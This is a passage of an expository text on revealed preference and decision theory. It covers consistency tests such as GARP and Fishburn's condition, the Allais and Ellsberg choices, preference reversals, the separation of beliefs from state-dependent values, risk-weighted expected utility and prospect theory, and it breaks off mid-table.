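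Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which compares two choices at a time. The generalized axiom (GARP) also rules out contradictions across longer chains of purchases. GARP is useful because, as Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, a finite set of budget choices satisfies it if and only if some utility function that always increases with money fits those choices (Echenique, 2019, *New developments in revealed preference theory*).

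Few people satisfy GARP exactly over dozens of choices, so researchers also measure how close they come. To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they shrink all the budgets in the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. If the woman had only 8 tokens each day, the other day's tickets would cost all 8, so her choices would no longer show a strict preference. Her index is therefore 0.8, where 1 means perfect consistency. Choi, Fisman and colleagues, in *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, interpret the shortfall as an upper limit on the share of her wealth that she wastes through inconsistency, in this case 20%.

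The observer can't tell from a pass which utility function is hers, since many may fit. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even when a theory permits only one representation of her preferences, he can fit ever larger sets of choices with functions that never approach the right one. It also proves that he can avoid this in many standard models if the outcomes are sums of money and she always prefers more.

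### The Allais choices

GARP tests for a stable ranking of purchases, which need not follow expected utility theory. The woman could pass the test while preferring £10 on heads to £10 on tails, even if she knew that the coin was fair. Expected utility theory also requires the independence axiom. The best-known evidence against that axiom is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

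| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of £1 million | Chance of £5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose A and D. If a utility function fits the choice of A over B, then

u(£1m) > 0.01 × u(£0) + 0.89 × u(£1m) + 0.10 × u(£5m).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(£1m) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(£1m) > 0.01 × u(£0) + 0.10 × u(£5m).

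If the same function fits the choice of D over C, then

0.90 × u(£0) + 0.10 × u(£5m) > 0.89 × u(£0) + 0.11 × u(£1m),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(£0) from both sides gives

0.01 × u(£0) + 0.10 × u(£5m) > 0.11 × u(£1m).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no utilities for the three prizes fit both choices. (Some other theories of choice do permit them.)

A computer program that checked these two choices against the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms one at a time would find no violation. Both choices contain the same smaller choice. A and B each give an 89% chance of £1 million, and C and D each give an 89% chance of nothing. In the remaining 11% of cases, the agent gets either £1 million (A and C) or a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million (B and D). The independence axiom requires that whichever of these she prefers on its own, she also prefers as part of the larger lotteries. But the observer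 never saw her make the smaller choice on its own, so, as Lim and Strzalecki point out, the axiom cannot be applied.

Peter Fishburn published a condition in 1975 that solves this problem. For each choice, the observer subtracts the probabilities of the rejected lottery from those of the chosen one.

| Choice | Nothing | £1 million | £5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1% | +11% | −10% |
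| D minus C | +1% | −11% | +10% |

The rows add up to zero in every column, so the two differences in expected utility must also add up to zero. They can't if A has a higher expected utility than B and D has a higher one than C, because both differences would then be positive. Fishburn proved that choices between lotteries fit some utility function if and only if no weighted average of such rows is zero in every column. Computers can check this quickly, even for large sets of choices.

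### Tests that are too easy to pass

Experimenters often choose lotteries at random to avoid favouring one theory. The largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, choices13k, contains lotteries chosen this way. Lim and Strzalecki checked the answers of 4,741 participants and found no violations of expected utility theory. But they also prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, any set of answers is certain to fit the theory. Each question introduces prizes that appear in no other question, so it is always possible to assign those prizes utilities that match the answer. To test the theory, an experimenter has to reuse the same prizes across questions, as Allais did.

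The test becomes harder to pass if the observer also assumes that people prefer more money to less. Under this assumption, 2,035 of the 4,741 participants faced questions on which they could have violated the theory, and 414 of them did.

Budget tests are also too easy to pass when they include few choices. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random from each budget. These simulated people were very likely to satisfy GARP if they made as few decisions as participants in most earlier experiments, but almost none reached an efficiency index of even 0.9 with 50 budgets.

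The economist Reinhard Selten proposed an index that subtracts the pass rate of random choosers from that of real people. If 95% of people pass the cycle test with three jobs, which random choosers pass 75% of the time, the test scores 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. A budget test that 81% of people pass and random choosers almost never pass scores about 0.81.

A test can also be too hard to pass if random errors look like violations. In Kahneman and Tversky's questions, if utility equals the prize in thousands, the riskier option has the higher expected utility by 0.20 when the alternative is a sure prize. The difference is only 0.05 in the other question, so a random error can more easily reverse the choice there. Such errors might explain some of the difference between 20% and 65%. Lim and Strzalecki suggest replacing the 80% chance of 4,000 with a lottery that gives a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance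 of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. The difference in expected utility is then 0.05 in both questions, so people who maximise expected utility but make equally large random errors in both should take the riskier option equally often.

### What the budget experiments found

In an experiment that Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv published in 2007, 93 Berkeley undergraduates each made 50 choices much like those in the ticket example. All of them knew the odds: the two states were equally likely for 47 students and had chances of one third and two thirds for the other 46. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) reanalysed the data without assuming any particular shape for the utility function.

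| What the choices had to fit | Exactly | Efficiency of 0.95 | Efficiency of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any utility function (GARP) | 16 (17%) | 61 (66%) | 75 (81%) |
| One that always ranks better odds of more money higher | 4 (4%) | 49 (53%) | 63 (68%) |
| Expected utility | 2 (2%) | 30 (32%) | 48 (52%) |

Most students therefore came close to having a stable ranking, and about half came close to maximising expected utility. Polisson and colleagues simulated random choices that satisfied GARP, and practically none also fitted expected utility, so the students who fitted it probably did not do so by luck. But expected utility fitted fewer students when the odds were unequal. At an efficiency of 0.90, it fitted 30 of the 47 students given equal odds and 18 of the 46 given unequal odds. A theory that lets people distort probabilities fitted 33 of those 46.

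In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) asked 127 students at the University of California, Irvine, to divide tokens between events under 20 budgets, without telling them the odds. In one task the events depended on a simulated stock price, and in another on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 chips with unknown proportions of each colour. They also gave the stock task to a panel of American adults and analysed the 501 who used a desktop or laptop computer.

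| Group and task | Fit any utility function | Fit subjective expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Students, stock price | 58% | 0% |
| Students, bag of chips | 67% | 1.6% |
| Panel, stock price | 44% | 1.8% |

Savage's theory, subjective expected utility, allows each person to have her own probabilities. Most of the students made choices that fit some utility function, and most of the panel did not, but almost nobody in either group made choices that fit Savage's theory. Small mistakes don't explain this. The students' choices in the stock task could be reconciled with the theory only if the students misperceived relative prices, and if the misperception varied between budgets by a factor of up to 2.5 on average. Still, about nine in ten students tended to put less money on an event when it became relatively expensive, so the choices weren't random.

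The results of the two experiments differ less than they seem to. In each, about 2% of people or fewer fitted expected utility exactly, and the much higher figures for the Berkeley students come from allowing some inefficiency. Exact pass rates for GARP are higher in the later experiment, probably because Echenique and colleagues applied it to two sets of ten budgets rather than one set of 50. Their test of Savage's theory assumes that people dislike risk or are neutral to it, so someone who enjoys gambling could fail it while maximising expected utility.

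An observer could use a stable ranking to predict many of these people's choices from similar budgets. But if a person satisfies GARP and fails the test of Savage's theory, the observer can't separate her ranking into a probability for each event and a utility for each sum of money. The theory then provides no basis for predicting what she would do if the odds changed.

### Preference reversals

People can also contradict themselves when an observer asks for their preferences in two different ways. Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of £10 over a 20% chance of £50. Asked what sure amount would be exactly as good as each bet, she says £8 for the safer one and £12 for the riskier one. If all her answers are right, then

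u(safer bet) > u(riskier bet) = u(£12) > u(£8) = u(safer bet).

People often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971, and many researchers have since replicated it. The opposite pattern is rare, which suggests that random error doesn't fully explain the reversals.

Her preferences may really form a cycle, or one of her prices may be wrong. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tried to find out which by also having people choose between each bet and a sure amount between the two prices, such as £10. If the woman takes £10 over the riskier bet, she priced that bet too high at £12. If she takes the safer bet over £10, she priced it too low at £8. If she does neither, her choices form a cycle. The researchers attributed nearly two thirds of the reversals to overpricing of the riskier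 bet and at most 10% to cycles.

*Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) disputes this method. The method discarded almost half of the reversals in the study of risky bets. It also couldn't detect a price that was too low for the riskier bet or too high for the safer one, because it counted only people who priced one bet above the sure amount and the other below it. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) found that people overpriced both kinds of bet, and the riskier kind much more.

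Li and Loomes ran an experiment on delayed payments, where the same reversals occur. They asked people to compare £1,600 in 18 months with £2,500 in five years, and repeated each question four times to allow for inconsistent answers. They found substantial numbers of cycles as well as overpricing. The payments were hypothetical and involved delay rather than risk, so the experiment doesn't settle what causes reversals between bets. The cause matters because an observer can ignore the prices and infer utilities from choices if the problem is overpricing, but no utility function fits choices that form cycles.

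### How finely to describe outcomes

An observer can reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. Someone who chooses B and wins nothing may regret giving up a guaranteed £1 million, whereas someone who chooses D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with C either. If the utilities are 1 for £5 million, 0.9 for £1 million, 0 for nothing, and −0.2 for nothing with regret, then A has an expected utility of 0.9 and B 0.899, while D has 0.1 and C 0.099. The theory then predicts A and D.

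The same method can make almost any choices look consistent. In the job example, the cycle would disappear if the observer counted "Leeds when the alternative was York" and "Leeds when the alternative was Hull" as different outcomes. This is the same problem as with random lotteries, because the observer can assign whatever utilities he needs to outcomes that never recur. But he can't ban all such detail, since whether Sen's dinner guest is being polite does depend on which apples are left.

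Economists usually limit the descriptions to money or goods. According to the blog post *Objects of revealed preference*, this often misrepresents what people value, because they also care about other things, such as what they leave for someone else.

Another limit is Thoma's requirement that the description fit the agent's beliefs about her options. *Objects of revealed preference* argues that a misleading description can meet this requirement. For example, a man knows that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but he is wrong about which is which and takes the petrol. "Taking petrol" and "taking water" correctly describe the options he believes he has, but he doesn't prefer petrol. The post suggests describing an act in terms that hold in every state the agent considers possible, such as "taking the cup on the left", and then listing what it would bring about in each state. This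 allows for mistakes and doubts, but leaves open how finely to describe the results.

The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Regret might then justify treating outcomes as different, but the mere fact that York was the alternative would not. The objection is that the observer must decide what it is rational to care about before he can learn what the agent cares about. If she has a strange but sincere preference, such as always taking the thing on the left, he will describe her choices wrongly.

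A more modest rule lets the observer add any outcome he likes, as long as he gives it the same utility wherever it recurs. He can then test the regret explanation with the choice that was missing from Allais's pair, between £1 million for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. Someone who loses this gamble has also given up a certain million. If regret explains why she chose A over B, then

u(£1m) > 10/11 × u(£5m) + 1/11 × u(nothing with regret),

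which is the earlier inequality divided by 0.11, with regret included. So she should take the million, whatever the exact utilities. If she takes the gamble instead, this explanation of her choices is wrong.

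## Separating values from beliefs

An agent's choices can pass every test of consistency and still leave an observer unsure what she values. Suppose two homeowners, Anna and Ben, are deciding whether to insure against fire. Anna thinks the chance of a fire is 1%, but she would have so much to replace afterwards that an extra pound would be worth three times as much to her after a fire as without one. Ben thinks the chance is 2.9% and values an extra pound equally either way.

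An insurer offers each of them a policy that pays £1,000 after a fire. With a premium of £x, the buyer gains £(1,000 − x) if there is a fire and loses £x if there isn't. These sums are small enough to treat every pound in a given state as worth the same. Anna buys the policy if

0.01 × 3 × (1,000 − x) > 0.99 × 1 × x,

and Ben buys it if

0.0294 × 1 × (1,000 − x) > 0.9706 × 1 × x.

Anna and Ben will both pay up to £29.41, and they will also agree about any other policy or bet on the fire. Each choice depends on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of a pound in that state. These products are 0.03 and 0.99 for Anna, and 0.0294 and 0.9706 for Ben. Both of Anna's numbers are 1.02 times Ben's, so every option has 1.02 times as much expected utility for her, and they rank the options in the same order.

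Anna's utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value she gets from a sum of money depends on the state in which she receives it. An observer who assumes that nobody has state-dependent utility will conclude that she puts the chance of a fire at 2.9%. If he instead assumes that everyone knows the true risk, which is 1%, he will conclude that Ben values money three times as much after a fire as without one.

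### The rescaling argument

The same thing can happen with any beliefs and any number of states. Let p(s) be the probability an agent gives to state s, and u_s her utility for outcomes in that state. Now choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and define new utilities

v_s = (p(s) / q(s)) × u_s.

Then q(s) × v_s = p(s) × u_s in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before, and an agent with beliefs q and utilities v would make the same choices. Choices among acts determine only the product of probability and utility in each state, so the observer can attribute to the agent any beliefs that give every state a nonzero probability.

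In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) points out that the observer can also add a different constant to the utilities in each state. If he adds 50 to all of Anna's utilities after a fire, the expected utility of each option rises by 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and her ranking stays the same. So her insurance choices don't even reveal whether she would prefer her house not to burn down.

The resulting errors can be large. In Tsakas's main example, a neurological illness has paralysed a man, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both states, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money much more if he can enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, her indifference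 means she gives him a 10% chance.

### Why consistent choices don't justify the assumption

Savage's theorem rules this out only if utility doesn't vary with the state, because otherwise the probability it gives each event isn't unique. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this problem with Savage in a letter about a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Savage agreed that it was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

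Savage's axioms do exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) shows which ones by imagining four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. In each, £x is worth x to him if she survives.

| Husband | Value of £x if she dies | Chance he gives her death | What his bets suggest about her death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Contradictory beliefs |
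| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Probability 1/3 |

The cautious husband contradicts himself when the prize changes. He can bet on his wife's death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she survives. With a prize of £100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to consider her death less likely than the other event. With a prize of £9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to consider her death more likely. The ascetic husband would give up all worldly things if his wife died and would rather not win anything then, so he prefers a bet that can't pay to a bet on her death. Both men violate one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can tell that something is wrong.

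The devastated and downhearted husbands each think their wife is as likely to live as to die. Both satisfy all of the axioms, yet an observer of their bets wrongly concludes that the devastated man is sure his wife will live and that the downhearted man considers her survival twice as likely as her death. The observer cannot detect these errors from the bets.

Further consistency tests have the same limit. Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank propose one in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*. It checks whether the amount of money halfway in value between two others is the same in bets on different events. The cautious husband fails because his midpoint between nothing and £100 is £50 if his wife lives and £25 if she dies. The downhearted husband passes because his midpoint is £50 in both states, even though every pound is worth half as much to him in one of them.

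An observer can test whether an agent's choices fit some utility function that is the same in all states, but not whether that function is the agent's own. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes an argument by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane that uses two currencies. Suppose a trader thinks that next month a pound will buy either one dollar or two, and she is indifferent between winning £100 in the first event and winning £100 in the second. If pounds have the same value to her in both events, she considers the events equally likely. But her indifference also means that she finds $100 if a pound buys one dollar exactly as good as $200 if it buys two. If dollars have the same value to her in both events, she must think the one-dollar rate twice as likely. The observer gets a different "unique" probability depending on which currency he treats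 as constant in value, and he can't determine from her choices which to use.

Ramsey's coin, which he used to measure differences in value, has the same problem. An agent who doesn't mind which side of a coin she bets on seems to give heads a probability of one half. Baccelli points out that she might instead give heads a probability of one third and value her winnings twice as much when the coin lands heads. Ramsey excluded this by requiring that she not care how the coin lands. That is plausible for most coins, but it is an assumption about her values that the observer has to make before measuring them.

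### Asking about hypothetical probabilities

An observer who doesn't know what Anna believes can ask her what she would prefer if she believed something else. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds these hypothetical preferences to the agent's actual ones and requires the two to be consistent.

Suppose the observer asks Anna and Ben what they would pay for the £1,000 policy if the chance of a fire were 20%. Ben would pay up to £200. Anna would pay up to £429, because 0.2 × 3 × 571 is about 0.8 × 429. The observer can work out from her answer that money is worth three times as much to her after a fire. He can then infer from the £29.41 she will actually pay that she believes the risk is 1%.

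This works if the values she expresses in the imagined case are the ones behind her real choices. The 1983 axioms use a single hypothetical probability, which the observer picks arbitrarily. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) finds that they therefore don't guarantee a unique belief. A later system, which *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises, requires the agent to rank lotteries whose prizes combine a state and an outcome, such as "a fire and £1,000". Her ranking then covers every hypothetical probability. But nobody can give Anna a lottery over whether her house burns down, so the observer has to trust her account of what she would choose. Even this system can't recover the devastated husband's belief, because he is indifferent to every bet on his wife's death, however likely he thinks it is.

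### Acts that influence the state

In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze proposed studying agents who can affect what happens. Anna can have her wiring repaired, which makes a fire less likely but doesn't change how much she would value money after a fire. How her precautions vary with her insurance coverage therefore provides information that her bets on the fire don't.

Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gets part of the answer from a single extra choice, with the observer controlling the influence. In his political example, the observer can donate to a candidate's campaign. Applied to Anna, the method would use £100 and a free repair to her wiring, and she would choose between two coin tosses:

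- Heads brings her the money and the repair, and tails brings her neither.
- Heads brings her only the money, and tails brings her only the repair.

Money is worth more to Anna if there is a fire, so the £100 is worth more to her while the wiring is still dangerous. She therefore prefers the toss that gives her either the money or the repair, but not both. Ben is indifferent between the tosses. The observer can infer from Anna's choice that 2.9% is too high an estimate of her belief, though not by how much. He doesn't need to know how far the repair reduces the risk, only that she thinks it does. The method doesn't work once the state is settled. If the wife's operation took place an hour ago and the husband is still waiting for news, nobody can influence the result, but he still has a belief about it.

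### The proxy method

Tsakas's 2025 method also works for facts that are already settled. The observer introduces another uncertain fact, which Tsakas calls a proxy. The agent may have strong feelings about the original question, but once she knows its answer, she must not care about the proxy.

In the case of the paralysed man, the proxy is a trial of a new drug. Doctors secretly enrol him and give him either the drug or a placebo, with equal probability. His wife knows the probabilities but not which one he received.

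1. He offers her bets on whether her husband received the drug, which pay only if he recovers. All of her possible winnings arrive in a world where he has recovered, so the special value of money in that world cancels out. Suppose the bets show that, if he recovers, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he had the drug.
2. He offers similar bets that pay only if her husband remains paralysed. Suppose these imply a 40% chance that he had the drug.
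3. He calculates how likely she thinks recovery is during the trial. If r is that probability, then 0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) must equal the known 50% chance of the drug, so r = 25%.
4. He removes the effect of the drug. The chance that her husband receives the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, and the chance that he receives the placebo is 50%. Her probability of recovery without the drug is therefore 0.05/0.5 = 10%.

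Since her belief is 10%, her indifference about the insurance policy shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. With this method, the observer has learned both her beliefs and her values.

The observer replaces the assumption that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers with a weaker one, that once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he received. The weaker assumption would be false if the drug had lasting side effects. She must also accept the 50% figure and believe that a placebo makes no difference to his recovery. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't confirm any of these three assumptions. The remaining condition is that she thinks the drug changes the chance of recovery, and her bets show this because the 80% and the 40% differ.

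If a trial isn't available, the observer might use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery, or build a proxy. In one of Tsakas's designs, the observer asks several doctors to predict the outcome and puts a green ball in an urn for each who predicts recovery and a red ball for each who doesn't. He then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. If it is green, he tells the wife what share of the green balls came from doctors. He then asks her how likely the drawn ball is to have come from a doctor if her husband recovers, and how likely if her husband doesn't.

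The arithmetic can magnify small errors. If the wife's bets had implied 75% instead of 80% in the first step, the final answer would have been 14% instead of 10%. She also has to reason backwards from her husband's health to his treatment, which many people find difficult. Tsakas lists errors in this kind of reasoning among the unsolved practical problems.

### Asking for beliefs directly

Asking the wife how likely she thinks recovery is brings the original problem back if she is paid for accuracy, because choosing what to report is then a choice among bets. Experimenters usually do pay for accuracy, for example with the quadratic scoring rule, which deducts a penalty proportional to the square of the error. Tsakas shows that the odds she reports are her real odds multiplied by the relative value of money in the two states. Her real odds of recovery are 1 to 9, and money is worth 81 times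 as much to her if he recovers. Her best response to the incentives is therefore to report 9 to 1, or 90%, although she believes the chance is 10%.

An unpaid answer avoids this distortion but, unlike a bet, doesn't reveal which beliefs an agent is ready to act on. She may also have other reasons to misstate what she thinks. Supporters of a political party, for instance, may exaggerate its chances to cheer it on. An observer who relies on direct answers needs reason to think that the agent knows her own beliefs and is reporting them honestly.

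### Whether the separation matters

Some early decision theorists thought this effort was unnecessary. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes their view that treating utility as the same in every state is just a convenient way to write the theory down. The resulting probabilities may differ from the agent's real beliefs, but they predict her choices equally well. A behaviourist can add that there is no further fact about Anna for the observer to miss.

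Anna and Ben go on agreeing even when they learn something new, which strengthens this reply. Suppose each of them discovers a fault in the wiring that is twice as common in houses that later burn down. Both double their odds of a fire, and both will now pay up to £57 for the policy. But if a trusted expert instead tells them that the risk is exactly 1%, Anna will still pay £29.41 while Ben will pay only £10, because the expert's figure replaces their beliefs instead of adding to them. The test in which the neighbour heard the weather forecast worked for the same reason. An observer can therefore separate an agent's values from her beliefs if he can get her to adopt a known probability and be sure that she has adopted it.

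The difference also matters to anyone who wants to use an agent's beliefs or serve her values. Tsakas gives the example of an investor who wants to know what a property expert thinks will happen to house prices, and doesn't care which houses the expert will buy. Similarly, someone choosing insurance for Anna and Ben who knows that the risk is 1% should pay £25 for Anna's policy but not for Ben's. He can't learn this from a record of their choices.

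Baccelli concluded in 2015 that any complete solution requires a notion of preference that goes beyond choice. If two agents with different beliefs and values would make the same choice from every set of acts, an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as their answers about hypothetical cases. Drèze and the economist Aldo Rustichini had allowed one exception, for agents who can influence the state. Baccelli argued in 2019 that there is another exception, because choices can sometimes identify beliefs even when the agent has no influence. He doesn't think this rescues the behaviourist programme, and describes the problem as more complex than people had thought but no less embarrassing.

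Baccelli's earlier claim seems right for agents who maximise expected utility and can't influence the state, if "evidence beyond choice" includes background knowledge of what people care about. Tsakas's method uses only bets, but they reveal the wife's belief only to an observer who already knows that she doesn't care which treatment her husband received, and the observer can't learn this from her bets.

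### When no probability fits

In the cases so far, many different probabilities could explain the agent's choices, but sometimes none can. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent can win £100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Winning balls out of 90 |
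|---|---|
| Red | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | 60 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are going by probabilities, the preference for red implies that they expect fewer than 30 black balls, but the preference for "black or yellow" implies that they expect more than 30, because "red or yellow" wins on every ball that isn't black.

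State-dependent utility can't explain these choices. Let w(colour) be the probability of that colour multiplied by the value of winning £100 when it comes up. The preference for red over black means that w(red) > w(black). The preference for black or yellow over red or yellow means that w(black) + w(yellow) > w(red) + w(yellow), so w(black) > w(red), which contradicts the first inequality. Rescaling the probabilities and utilities can't remove the contradiction because it leaves these products unchanged.

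People who choose this way seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the odds "ambiguity". In a 1989 model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst case in that range. In Ellsberg's urn, the worst case is 30 winning balls for red, none for black, 30 for "red or yellow" and 60 for "black or yellow", so the agent makes the common choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

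An observer who ignores ambiguity may mistake an agent's reaction to missing information for a belief or a value. Suppose a patient prefers an old treatment that works a third of the time to a new one whose success rate could be anything from zero to two thirds. If the observer assumes she puts the new treatment's success rate at the midpoint, also a third, he will conclude that she dislikes something else about it, such as its side effects. But she may be reluctant to rely on a treatment that nobody knows much about. He can check whether she still prefers the old treatment after a large trial puts the new one's success rate at exactly a third. If she no longer minds which she gets, the side effects weren't the reason.

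The observer can also check whether an agent is reluctant to bet on either of two outcomes. Suppose she finds a bet on black and a bet on yellow each exactly as good as a bet with a known 20% chance. If these were her probabilities, she should treat a bet on "black or yellow" as having a 40% chance. If she treats it as having a 67% chance, the 27-point gap reflects her reluctance to bet on unknown odds.

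Ambiguity can even help the observer separate beliefs from values. Suppose Anna thinks that the chance of a fire could be anything from 1% to 3%, and judges each option by whichever chance is worst for it. To redescribe her as someone who values money equally in both states, the observer would have to divide her expected utilities at 1% by 1.02, as before, and those at 3% by 1.06. Unlike dividing everything by the same number, this can change which case is worst for an option, and so which option she chooses. Her choices can then show that money is worth more to her after a fire. Baccelli (2019) argues that theories which depart from expected utility are less vulnerable to the problem for structural reasons. Tsakas cites Lasse Mononen's 2023 paper, *State-dependent utility and ambiguity*, among those that solve the problem for some of these theories, but notes that it remains in others.

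## Separating values from attitudes to risk

An observer who knows exactly what an agent believes can still misread her values if he doesn't know how she treats risk. Suppose Clara owns a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. She knows the coin is fair and would sell the ticket for as little as $25, although it pays $50 on average. The $25 is her certainty equivalent for the ticket, the sure amount she finds exactly as good.

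Each extra dollar may matter less to her than the last. If her utility for a sum of money is its square root, $100 has a utility of 10 and $25 a utility of 5, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as $25. Or every dollar may matter equally to her, but she may give uncertain prizes less weight than their probability. If her utility is the number of dollars and a prize with probability p gets a weight of p², the ticket is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, again the same as $25.

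The square-root account implies that going from nothing to $25 is as big an improvement for her as going from $25 to $100. On the weighting account, the second step is three times as big as the first. The observer can't find out which is right by offering her more tickets with a single prize, because on both accounts a chance p of winning $x is worth p² × x dollars to her. The same is true on many accounts in between, such as one that combines a utility of x^0.75 with a weight of p^1.5.

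The three accounts give different values for a ticket that pays $100 on heads and $36 on tails. On the square-root account, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so Clara should value it at $64. On the weighting account, she counts the guaranteed $36 in full and gives a weight of 0.25 to the extra $64 she would get on heads, so she should value the ticket at $36 + 0.25 × $64 = $52. The intermediate account gives about $57.

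### Risk-weighted expected utility

The weighting account is an example of risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts by rearranging the ordinary expected utility formula. Instead of multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability, one can start from the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and add each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting it. Buchak then replaces those probabilities with a function r of them. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, then

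REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. An agent with a convex r, such as r(p) = p², is risk-avoidant. She gives proportionally less weight to improvements as they become less likely.

Buchak's example is a man choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is

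1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

so someone who maximises expected utility just prefers it. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 3.10 and he takes the stable job. With r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88. These men all agree about how good each outcome would be, but an observer who assumed that they maximised expected utility would conclude that they disagreed.

Under the p² rule, a lottery is worth the average of the worse result from two independent tries. If Clara tossed the coin twice and received the smaller of the two prizes, she would get $100 a quarter of the time and $36 otherwise, which averages $52.

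The weight of an outcome therefore depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. For Clara, a 50% chance of $36 has a weight of 0.25 if she otherwise gets nothing and 0.75 if she otherwise gets $100.

Buchak proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than those of expected utility theory, can be represented by exactly one probability function, one risk function and one utility function (apart from its scale and zero point). The axioms permit the Allais choices. With enough data, an observer could in principle recover all three functions, provided that the same risk function applies to all the agent's choices. Armendt discusses whether it does in *On Risk and Rationality*. If Clara is bold with money and cautious about her health, a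 doctor who relied on a risk function estimated from her bets would misjudge her attitude to medical risks.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory also lets people weight probabilities, but its outcomes are gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now. In the version that Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, use, the value of a bet that brings a gain with probability p and a loss otherwise is

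w⁺(p) × u(gain) + w⁻(1 − p) × λ × u(loss).

The functions w⁺ and w⁻ weight the probabilities of gains and losses, and u(loss) is negative. The number λ measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss counts than a gain. Researchers commonly estimate it at about 2, though it varies widely between people. For a bet with two prizes, both gains, the formula has the same form as Buchak's, so we can't use Clara's ticket for $100 or $36 to distinguish the two theories.

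Loss aversion can make an agent's attitude to risk seem to change with what she regards as already hers. Suppose that Clara weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), but values every dollar equally and doesn't distort probabilities. If she has nothing and is offered a ticket that pays $100 or $36 with equal probability, she sees two gains and values the ticket at $68, its average. Now suppose she is given $68 and comes to think of it as hers. Exchanging it for the ticket would mean gaining or losing $32, which she values at 0.5 × 32 − 0.5 × 2 × 32 = −16, as bad as losing $8 for sure. She would therefore accept as little as $60 to avoid the gamble, though the possible final amounts are the same as before. An observer who recorded only final amounts would infer that she dislikes risk in the second case but not in the first.

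### Measuring utility when the weights are unknown

The standard gamble gives the wrong utilities if the agent distorts the stated probabilities. In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published the trade-off method, which avoids this problem. The observer asks Clara to compare two lotteries instead of a lottery and a sure thing, and keeps the probabilities the same throughout.

An experimenter first asks an agent what prize x would make "x on heads, nothing on tails" exactly as good as "$16 on heads, $4 on tails". The experimenter then replaces the $16 with the agent's answer and repeats the question.

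| Question | Answer on the square-root account | Answer on the weighting account |
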